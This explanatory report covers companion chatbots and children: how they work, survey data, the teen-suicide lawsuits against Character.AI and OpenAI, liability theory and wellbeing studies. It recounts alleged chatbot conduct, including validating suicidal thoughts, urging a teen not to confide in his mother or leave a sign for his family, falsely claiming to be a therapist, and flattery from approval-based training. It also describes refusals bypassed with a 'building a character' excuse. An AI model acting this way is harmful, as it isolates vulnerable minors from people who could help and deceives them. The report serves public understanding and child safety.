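# Child-safety rules for AI chatbots and companions: proof of safety, crisis handling and the evidence of harm to minors

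## What companion chatbots are and how children use them

A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like replies and can sustain a social relationship with a user over many conversations. Some companies build products for this purpose, such as Character.AI and Replika. Others sell general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which are offered for any task but which some users talk to as they would to a friend. Many of these users are minors (people under 18). Several teenagers have died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026, *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*). American states have since begun to regulate operators, the companies that make chatbots available to users and carry the legal duties.

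### How a language model becomes a companion

Every companion chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. It produces a reply by making that prediction repeatedly. On its own, the model has no name, character or record of past users. The operator adds these, mostly by controlling the text the model receives.

The persona comes from instructions that the operator places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. For a homework tool, the instructions might specify short answers with the working shown. For a companion, they give a name, an age, a history, a way of talking and an attitude towards the user. They might describe a shy classmate who is always glad when the user comes back. The model then produces replies that fit the description. On Character.AI, users write and share many of these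 descriptions, so the app offers a very large number of characters. Replika gives each user a single companion to name and shape.

Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model its instructions again, along with the conversation so far. The conversation therefore acts as further instructions. If a hundred messages have built up a romance, or a shared belief that nobody at home understands, the most likely reply is another in the same vein, and a safety rule at the top is only a few lines among many pages of text. Models can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a very long conversation the software has to drop or condense the oldest part.

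Persistent memory lets a companion chatbot use earlier conversations to shape later ones over weeks and months. The software saves facts about the user or searches old chats, then adds the relevant passages to the text the model uses to generate its next reply. For example, the companion might ask on Thursday about an exam the user mentioned on Monday. The model hasn't changed since Monday and has only received a longer text, but a 14-year-old could easily take the question as a sign of interest.

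Voice adds tone, pauses and laughter. Some systems transcribe the user's speech, pass the text to the model and read the reply aloud in a synthetic voice. Newer ones process sound directly and can react to how the user sounds. Notifications need hardly any AI, since the app just sends a message at a set hour or when the user has been silent for a while. The message often comes in the character's name, so the companion seems to have started the conversation.

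Once a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on human judgements. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A separate model learns to predict their choices and scores the chatbot's replies, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its replies score higher. People tend to like being agreed with, so this training can push a chatbot towards agreement and flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The company partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

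An operator can also optimise for the time users spend talking, as Chai Research, the maker of the companion app CHAI, described doing in a 2023 paper. Its researchers trained a scoring model on signs that users would carry on talking, used it to choose among candidate replies, and lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, a synthesis of consultations with AI companies and specialists in child development, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) worries that this incentive is general. She compares chatbots with social media recommendation systems, which use likes and watch time as measures of value, and argues that warmth and agreeableness could become profitable in the same way. Her argument relies on analogy, and the Chai paper covers only one company, but she is right to treat persona, style of validation and memory as settings that product teams can change,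 because the model doesn't fix any of them.

### Why the line between the two products blurs

Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and CHAI sell a relationship with a chatbot, while ChatGPT and Gemini are sold as tools. But general-purpose chatbots have most of the same features. They follow instructions about how to behave and draw on the conversation so far, and many versions have memory and a voice. A user can turn one into a companion with one sentence asking it to play a role, or just by coming back every evening to talk about the day.

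A child can easily go from using a chatbot for schoolwork to using it for reassurance. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who uses ChatGPT and Gemini to make practice questions and understand concepts from class. Before one of his first chemistry tests, he was so afraid of failing that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he and his grades would be OK. Neugnot-Cerioli studies patterns of interaction instead of types of product because a general chatbot "can become a companion in private".

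*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 59% of American teenagers surveyed in autumn 2025 used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. If one in six of those ChatGPT users goes to it for company, they outnumber all the teenagers who use Character.AI. A rule that covered only dedicated companion apps could therefore miss most of the children it was meant for.

### How many children have used a chatbot

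The best starting point for the United States is a survey by Faverio and Sidoti of the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. They questioned 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025, using a panel recruited mainly by random sampling of home addresses. The survey found that 64% ever use an AI chatbot. About three in ten used one daily, including 16% who did so several times a day or almost constantly. Use was higher at ages 15 to 17 (68%) than at 13 and 14 (57%). Character.AI was more common among teenagers in households earning under $75,000 (14%) than in those earning more (7%), while ChatGPT was more common in the higher-income households. The survey predates Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, which the company announced on 29 October 2025 and fully implemented by 25 November.

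Parents somewhat underestimate their teenagers' use of chatbots. About half of the parents in the same survey said that their teenager uses them (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026).

In 2025, the online-safety charity Internet Matters published a survey of 1,000 children in Britain. Neugnot-Cerioli reports that 64% of those aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot, most often for schoolwork and information. Pew also found 64%, but the British sample starts four years younger, so the two figures are not directly comparable. ChatGPT was the most used chatbot in Britain too, at 43%, ahead of Gemini (32%) and My AI (31%), the chatbot built into Snapchat.

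Newer American figures are higher, and they include children under 13, the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families and campaigns on children's safety online, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from the nonprofit's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that 65% had ever used AI in their free time. The share was 36% at age 9, 55% at 11 and 73% at 13, and 77% among teenagers as a whole. Weekly use was lower, at 47% of teenagers and 26% of those aged 9 to 12. Some growth since Pew's 64% seems likely, but the difference between that figure and 77% is not a reliable measure of a year's growth, because the pollsters and the questions differ.

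Two surveys from 2026 reported higher figures. Common Sense Media (2026) announced in June that 86% of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 use AI, nearly a quarter of them every day. That figure covers all AI use, not only use in free time. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. Its preliminary release in July put AI use at four in five, and NPR reported in October that the full results showed 90% using chatbots. The students attend schools in the charity's own programmes, so neither of its figures describes American children as a whole.

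### How many use one for company or support

Many more American teenagers have used a chatbot than have confided in one, a distinction often lost in headlines. In the Pew survey results that McClain and colleagues published in February 2026, 57% had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun, but only 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. That 12% is about a fifth of the teenagers who use chatbots at all, and very roughly two and a half million people.

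The most quoted figure on companions is six times as large. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), the report of an earlier Common Sense Media survey, found that nearly three in four American teenagers had used an AI companion. Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) puts the share who used one regularly, meaning at least a few times a month, at 52%. The survey questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It is odd, though, that a few months later Pew found a smaller share of teenagers using any chatbot than Robb and Mann had found using companions.

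The definition is probably most of the explanation. Robb and Mann described companions to their respondents as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and a chatbot that answers at any hour fits that wording fairly easily. They excluded homework help and image generators but, as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) notes, counted ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions. The survey also counted anyone who had tried a companion once, whereas Pew asked what teenagers "ever use". The three-in-four figure is therefore a fair measure of how many teenagers have come across this sort of conversation, but it is a poor guide to how many have an artificial friend.

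The same survey's results on purpose are much closer to Pew's. A third said they used companions for social interaction and relationships, 18% for conversation practice and 12% for emotional or mental health support. The California School Boards Association's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* gives these as shares of all respondents, but Education Week (2025) gives them as shares of those who had used a companion. If Education Week is right, about a quarter of all teenagers use companions socially and about 9% use them for emotional support. Either way, roughly one teenager in ten uses them for support.

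Just over one in ten students in The Jed Foundation's schools talked to AI for companionship, which fits this picture, and nearly a third asked it for advice on relationships or problems. Nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, which seems not to fit. But that question is about mood, so it seems to include students who are stressed by an essay and ask for help with it. NPR's summary, that nearly two-thirds use chatbots both for schoolwork and "as companions, or when they are stressed", combines the narrow question about companionship with the broader one about mood.

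Separate surveys cover the use of chatbots for mental health advice, and these include young adults as well as minors. A team led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025. More than an eighth had sought such advice from generative AI, according to Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots*. By June 2026, a newer study had found that nearly one in five American teenagers and young adults had done so, according to Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). Participants aged 18 to 21 were significantly more likely to have sought this advice than those aged 12 to 14, so the share among minors is probably lower than the overall figure. Female respondents were more than twice as likely as male respondents to have sought it.

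In the British survey, 35% said that chatting with a chatbot feels like "talking to a friend". The figure was 50% among children the charity classed as vulnerable, such as those who receive special educational support or need professional help with a health condition. These figures measure how a conversation feels, and a child may feel this way even after asking a chatbot about fractions. In 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, surveyed 1,000 American high school students, and 19% said that they "or a friend" had used AI to have a romantic relationship, according to Futurism. Five friends could all answer yes because one of them had such a relationship, so the share of students who have had one may be far lower.

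The largest survey, which Gallup published with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital in November 2026, covered more than 16,000 young people around the world. A third said they had an AI companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must also have a human friend.

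In the 2026 survey from the Youth AI Safety Institute, only 11% of the teenagers who use AI said they enjoy it "a lot", the widest gap between use and enjoyment for any screen medium in the survey. Only 4% of the children named ChatGPT as the platform they could not live without. Supreet Mann, who directs research at Common Sense Media, suggests that many children treat a chatbot like a search engine or feel ambivalent about it. These overall figures can hide a small group with a strong attachment, and lawmakers have had that group in mind.

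### The first laws

New York's companion chatbot law, the first in the United States, took effect on 5 November 2025. California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. More states passed laws during 2026, and on 10 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law.

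## The deaths and lawsuits behind the rules

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. He had been talking to ChatGPT for seven months. By then a Florida mother had sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, and other families have sued since. Most of what the public knows about these deaths comes from the families' complaints, which quote the chat logs at length but selectively. No jury has yet weighed the evidence in any of the cases described here.

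### Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta

Sewell Setzer III of Florida began using Character.AI in April 2023, around his 14th birthday. Over the following months he left the junior varsity basketball team, his grades fell and he kept to his room, according to his mother's account in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. His parents found him a tutor and a therapist, but they didn't know about his relationship with a chatbot that played the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen. He died in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, discovered the conversations afterwards.

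Garcia sued in October 2024, in what she describes as the first American wrongful-death case against an AI company over a suicide. Her complaint, drafted by Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law (2024), named the company, its two founders and Google as defendants. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), her written statement to a Senate subcommittee, describes sexual role-play and a chatbot that falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She said that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it wasn't human or that he should talk to a person, and that the app had no way of alerting an adult. Her lawyers at Tech Justice Law also say that a character urged him to stay "loyal" by avoiding "other women", and that the replies repeatedly steered the conversation back to suicide.

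On his last night, Sewell asked the character what would happen if he came home to her right then. The character replied, "Please do, my sweet king." This is alarming only when read with the earlier messages about suicide. On its own it reads like romantic fiction, and a filter that checks one message at a time would probably let it through.

Character.AI expressed its condolences and announced new safeguards, including a pop-up that directed users to a crisis line. Its head of trust and safety told reporters that Sewell had rewritten some of the chatbot's replies to make them explicit, which the app allowed. In court, the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but the judge declined to accept this at that early stage. Mondaq, a legal publisher, notes that in May 2025 the court let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead, while leaving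 open whether the chatbot was a "product". In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so the court never ruled on whether the app was defective or contributed to Sewell's death.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died three months before Sewell, but her parents sued later. Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) announced their suit on 16 September 2025, along with two others against Character.AI. According to The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025), the lawsuit describes her as an honour-roll student who felt isolated when she began confiding in Hero, a Character.AI chatbot. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1209* reports three months of daily conversations.

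Her parents told CBS News that they had carefully monitored her online life but had never heard of Character.AI. When police searched her phone, they found the app open to a "romantic" conversation. Her mother later found that other chatbots on the app had sent Juliana sexually explicit messages. The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025) reports the family's allegation that Juliana told Hero several times that she planned to end her life and that the chatbot offered no resources or help. It did offer to listen, with messages such as "I'm here to lend an ear whenever you need it".

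Juliana had written "I will shift" over and over in her journal, and Sewell had written the same words in his. Both seem to have hoped to pass into the character's world. They could have picked up the idea on TikTok, where "reality shifting" was already popular among teenagers before Character.AI launched. The lawsuits' claim that the chatbots reinforced the belief is therefore more plausible than a claim that they created it.

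Character.AI responded to the Colorado suit by saying it cared about its users' safety and had invested heavily in it. The January 2026 settlements also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, apparently including the Peraltas'. The company announced its bankruptcy in October.

### Adam Raine

The *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, describes how his use of ChatGPT changed. He first used it for homework, asking about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs in September 2024. In October he asked about the rules for teenage drivers. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and his dog died. In December he wrote that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch".

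The family alleges that his daily use rose from under an hour that December to nearly four hours by March 2025, and that he sent more than 300 messages on a single day in his last weeks. He was using GPT-4o, which had memory switched on by default. According to the complaint, over these months ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discussed his plans and offered to help him write a letter to his parents, and he told it about several attempts.

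The family also alleges that ChatGPT distanced Adam from the people around him. When he said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see. After Adam had a hard conversation with his mother, ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. He then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to. If the quotation is accurate and complete, this is the most damaging exchange in the case, because Adam was proposing to let another person intervene.

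The family's lawyers acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources when Adam asked a question, but they describe a pattern in which he pressed further and the conversation went on. In one exchange, ChatGPT at first resisted and gave crisis resources, then answered once he said he was building a character. ChatGPT had earlier offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing, so he may have learned the excuse from that reply.

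OpenAI's software also scores messages for signs of self-harm. The family says it flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the weekly number rose from two or three in December to over 20 in April. None of these flags ended a conversation or notified his parents. The final image he sent, a few hours before his mother found him, scored zero for self-harm risk, although the family says it showed his preparations.

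In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, quoted by Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI called the death "a tragedy" but denied that ChatGPT caused it. The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also cited his own statements that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, he told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

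OpenAI also accuses Adam of breaking its terms of use. According to Gizmodo, the rules it cites require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. This looks like the weakest part of OpenAI's defence, because a ban on using a chatbot for self-harm gives a suicidal child little protection, and OpenAI let teenagers open accounts without checking whether a parent had agreed.

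In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quotes "selective portions" of the chats. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal. By mid-December, according to OpenAI, the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

The Raines' case is still pending. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined it with eleven other suits over ChatGPT and paused them all until a single judge could take charge. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. A joint proceeding avoids contradictory rulings, but it also makes the Raines, the first family to sue OpenAI, wait for the other cases.

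### The cases filed since

Most of those other suits concern adults. Five of the first eight cases involve deaths, and *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mainly by law professors, gives the ages of those who died as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Child-safety rules would have applied to the two who were under 18. The 17-year-old was Amaurie Lacey, whose father, Cedric, is suing OpenAI.

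The newest case over a minor's death is that of Mathias Habib, 15, whose family sued in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family alongside the Social Media Victims Law Center, he was healthy, had no history of mental illness and was at the top of his class. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father describes "a few conversations" over three months, much lighter use than Adam Raine's. The lawyers say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

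They expect the case to join the coordinated proceeding. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which predates the Habib suit, OpenAI addresses that litigation in general and asks readers to reserve judgement because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That caution is fair for a case known mainly from a press release by one side's lawyers.

States have begun to sue as well. Kentucky brought the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm, against Character.AI, in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the Florida Attorney General also wants to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

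*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that large passages of the eight complaints are identical because the states share the same outside lawyers. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states have an easier task than the families, because a state can usually win a deception case by proving that a company misled consumers, without showing that the product caused a particular death.

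### What the cases share and where they differ

In all the children's cases detailed above, the conversations went on for months without the parents knowing what was in them. Teenagers hide a lot from their parents, so the secrecy alone proves little about chatbots, but Adam Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. None of the products alerted a parent to what the child had disclosed, however clear the messages became.

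The children's use varied widely. Juliana Peralta talked to Hero daily, and Adam Raine spent hours a day on ChatGPT. Mathias Habib had only a few conversations, according to his father. A limit on daily use might have affected Juliana and Adam but would have made little difference to Mathias.

The cases also differ in whether the chatbot gave crisis referrals. Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta allegedly received none, while Adam Raine received more than a hundred if OpenAI's count is right. A rule requiring chatbots to show a hotline number would have changed the two Character.AI cases, but it would have changed little in the Raine case, where the chatbot showed the number and the conversation continued.

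The Character.AI cases centred on role-play, in which a fictional partner drew the children into a shared story. Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT as a confidant, and used fiction only as a reason for his requests when it didn't readily comply. The Habib complaint describes a discussion of ideas, with no romance or fiction. These differences make it hard to protect children by banning one type of conversation. A filter could recognise sexual role-play with a 14-year-old fairly easily, but it might not distinguish a harmful conversation about whether life is worth living from an ordinary philosophy lesson.

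The children's earlier health differed too. Adam told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, in a message quoted in his parents' complaint. Sewell was seeing a therapist, though his mother says he changed in 2023, the year he started using the app. Juliana felt isolated. The Habib case is the only one in which the lawyers claim there was no earlier difficulty.

The cases resemble each other partly because of the lawyers. The Social Media Victims Law Center is involved in the Setzer, Peralta, Lacey and Habib suits, and Tech Justice Law in three of those four. The petition to coordinate the ChatGPT cases lists the product's dangerous features as a memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details", human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy and constant availability. The Raine complaint, which a different firm wrote, uses nearly the same words, and Garcia's Senate testimony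 has a similar list. Lawyers also take the cases with the worst transcripts, so the suits document the kinds of exchange that have occurred but not how common they are.

### Defective design and failure to warn

The families rely on product liability law, which American courts developed for things like cars and power tools. Under strict liability, a maker has to pay for harm that a defective product causes even if it took reasonable care. The families usually add negligence claims, which require them to show that the company was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, describes these claims as applying familiar doctrines to a novel situation, where the alleged harm comes from conversation.

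California has two tests for a defective design, and the Raines argue that GPT-4o fails both. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a use that the maker could foresee. The Raines argue that nobody would expect a homework helper to become a child's confidant and then encourage his suicide. Under the second, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and evidence that a safer design was available helps to show this.

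As evidence, the Raines point to OpenAI's earlier rules. From 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests involving self-harm. In May 2024, days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to give users "a space" to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. ChatGPT still refused requests for copyrighted books and song lyrics. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to make ChatGPT refuse firmly and chose not to do so for suicide.

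The comparison is effective, but it leaves out the harm a refusal can do. Refusing a request for song lyrics harms nobody, whereas a child who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts and gets "I can't answer that" might feel rejected and stop telling anyone. OpenAI could reasonably want ChatGPT to listen, but an instruction to keep going is much harder to defend when the user has described attempts and asks about methods. The family's strongest argument about the design is therefore that nothing required the conversation to stop or a person to step in at any point.

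Company rules can also show whether a chatbot's offensive reply was a malfunction or the company's choice. The best example, which does not involve a death, is a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, parts of which Reuters published in August 2025. It set out what the company's chatbots could say. They were allowed "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child's attractiveness, but not to describe sexual acts to a child in role-play or call a child under 13 sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

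Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. That is hard to fully accept, because staff had written out which romantic replies to children were acceptable and where the limit lay. The document doesn't show how many children received such replies. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day, and a month later he chaired the hearing where Garcia testified and asked Congress to ban "romantic or sensual" output for children.

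The failure-to-warn claims are simpler. A maker must warn users of dangers it knew about or could have discovered. The Raines say OpenAI should have told families about the risk of dependency and about safeguards that weaken in long conversations. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. The complaint also cites OpenAI's later test results, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions with single prompts and 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. The prompts may also have differed, so length might not explain the whole gap.

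Character.AI faced a related accusation about age ratings. Garcia told senators that the company had marketed its app as safe for children aged 12 and over, and the Social Media Victims Law Center said the app's Google Play rating, for children as young as 13, was fraudulent. A false assurance may be easier to prove than a missing warning, because a family suing over a missing warning has to persuade a jury that someone would have read it and acted. Adam's parents say they would have prevented or monitored his use, but Juliana's parents had never heard of the app, so they might never have seen a notice on its download page.

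### What a transcript can and cannot prove

A complete chat log is unusually good evidence because few deaths by suicide leave such a detailed account of the final weeks. It records what the child wrote and what the chatbot replied, with the time of each message. It also shows whether a crisis referral appeared and whether the conversation then continued. The operator's records can add what the classifiers flagged, with what confidence scores, and whether anyone acted on it.

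The log still needs checking because Character.AI users could edit the replies, so a court would have to establish who wrote each line. Families also don't always control the evidence. Garcia told senators that she had not been allowed to read her son's last messages because Character.AI claimed them as trade secrets. In the Raine complaint, the figures for flagged messages come from the family, and a court would need OpenAI's internal records to confirm what its systems registered at the time.

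What a child types may also be untrue. Adam told ChatGPT that he was building a character, though his other messages suggested he was talking about himself. He also told it that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, which OpenAI now uses in its defence. Both sides quote his messages, but he is no longer alive to explain what he meant.

The families' cases are weakest on causation. In the Raine case, the family must show that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in the death. It needn't have been the only cause, so earlier illness doesn't defeat the claim by itself, and a company can be liable for making a vulnerable child's condition worse. But under California's standard jury instructions, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. American courts have also often treated suicide as an independent act for which the defendant is not liable,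 although they make exceptions where the defendant could foresee it. The families will argue that hundreds of flagged messages made suicide foreseeable.

No transcript can show what would have happened without the chatbot. Adam's hours on ChatGPT and his messages about self-harm rose together. ChatGPT may have been making him worse, or he may have been getting worse for other reasons and using it more as a result, or both. The exchange about leaving a sign for his family is stronger evidence because it identifies a moment when a different reply might have brought someone into his room. Even then, a jury would have to judge whether he would have followed better advice and whether his family could have kept him safe.

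The Habib case lacks the most obvious rival explanation, earlier illness, but a similar gap in the evidence remains. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2018 that more than half of people who died by suicide in 27 American states had no known mental health condition. The lack of a known condition therefore does not show that a chatbot caused the death. Mondaq notes that the San Francisco court has yet to decide duty, defect or causation in the Raine case. When it does, the transcripts will need support from medical records, friends and relatives, and experts who can compare the weeks before and after each child began to confide in a chatbot.

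## What studies show about chatbots and adolescents' wellbeing

Studies comparing large numbers of people still provide only limited evidence of how chatbots affect teenagers in general. Most question each person only once, and the main randomised trials of everyday chatbots have recruited adults. The evidence on suicide is even more limited. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the American helpline Crisis Text Line, found no study that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affect their risk of suicide.

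### What teenagers write about their companions

Reddit posts show in detail what teenagers do with companion chatbots, but not how many do it. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 communities to 3,930 that seemed to come from teenagers. They used a language model to infer each author's age from clues such as mentions of exams, teachers and parents. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's teenage labels were correct, and it missed about a quarter of the posts that should have had that label, though nobody verified any author's real age.

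The teenagers described comfort, a sense of being recognised, and a place to try out identities or practise relationships. They also described attachments they could not control, chatbots that took the place of friends, and trouble at school. Some felt guilt or obligation towards a chatbot, or grief over one, even though they knew it was artificial. Reminding teenagers that a chatbot isn't a person may therefore do little for those who are already attached.

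The study's method was weighted towards problems. The keyword search gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress, and the instructions for extracting quotations prioritised dependence and difficulty stopping. The study is good evidence that these experiences exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by using general forums, where casual users and sceptics also post. It compared 1,489 posts from two communities for teenagers with 139 from six communities for parents. Emotional support came up as a benefit in 27% of the teenagers' posts and 5% of the parents'. Sexual or age-inappropriate content came up as a risk in 47% of the parents' posts and 6% of the teenagers'. Attachment and dependence came up at similar rates, in 19% of the teenagers' posts and 16% of the parents'.

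Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what parents can notice. Parents can notice hours of late-night chatting without reading the messages, and sexual messages stand out when they do read them. A conversation about a fight with a friend looks like any other, so parents tend to miss it. This explanation is plausible and fits the lawsuits, in which parents knew little of what their children had confided. But 5% of 139 posts is about seven, and parents may be more likely to write when they have just found something shocking. That alone could explain much of the gap on sexual content.

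### Surveys of loneliness, depression and sleep

A September 2026 review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, found that most of the research was cross-sectional, meaning it measured AI use and mental health at the same time. Such studies can show that lonely people use chatbots more, but not whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

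The largest example covers adults. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users of generative AI had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. If 20 in every 100 other adults had that level of depression, 30% higher odds would mean about 25 in every 100 daily users. The link was stronger among younger adults. The survey counted use for work, study and company together, so the result is hard to apply to companion chatbots.

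The reason for using a chatbot seems to matter more than the amount. Nagata and colleagues describe a study of Chinese college students in which depression was associated with using AI for companionship but not with using it to learn. In another study, young adults who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning and exploration had less of both. Using AI for emotional support was also associated with more loneliness, but only among men.

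ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports on Stanford research in which companionship seemed to reinforce loneliness among some Character.AI users, particularly those with limited social networks. By contrast, *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* reports that, in a large study of Japanese adults, companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most of all among the very lonely. The two results can both be true, since the products, countries and measures differ, but together they rule out any simple claim that companions are bad for lonely people.

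*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* links emotional abuse to anxiety and stronger dependence on AI in adolescents. A child who is belittled at home might well value a listener that never gets angry, but this explanation is a guess because the researchers did not ask about motives.

The evidence on sleep is weaker than public discussion suggests. Nagata and colleagues list sleep problems, loneliness and trouble with friends among the difficulties associated with problematic AI use in adolescents, but at least two of the three papers they cite for that list studied college students. Problematic use is also defined as use that the person struggles to control or that interferes with life, so some overlap with poor sleep is part of the measure itself.

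Hinduja and Patchin (2026), whose results Nagata and colleagues summarise, asked 3,466 American adolescents directly about harm from chatbots. 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts, with higher figures among younger respondents. A questionnaire can't confirm these figures. Some respondents may have counted a dark role-play or a clumsy reply as encouragement, and some teenagers give joke answers, which inflate figures most for rare experiences. But even if the true shares were a tenth of those reported, each would still be more than one adolescent in a hundred.

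### Experiments with adolescents

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested how a chatbot's manner affects children aged 11 to 15. They showed 284 parent-child pairs the same two transcripts. In both, a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages the student to speak up. In the "relational" version, the chatbot talks like a devoted friend, with lines such as "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the "transparent" version, it explains that AI has no feelings and refers to what many students experience. The transcripts were almost equal in length, and the researchers published their plan in advance.

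More of the children preferred the relational chatbot than the transparent one, while parents were more likely than children to choose the transparent one. On five-point scales, the children rated the relational chatbot higher for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83), for seeming human (4.03 against 3.30) and for trust (3.95 against 3.64). The gap in closeness is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. Kim and colleagues say the children found the two styles similarly helpful, but the mean helpfulness ratings, 4.29 for the relational chatbot and 3.88 for the transparent one, are further apart than those for trust. Making a chatbot more transparent in this way might also make it seem less helpful.

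Children who preferred the relational style had poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children who made a choice. This finding matters most for lawmakers because it suggests that the warmest products appeal most to children with the least support elsewhere.

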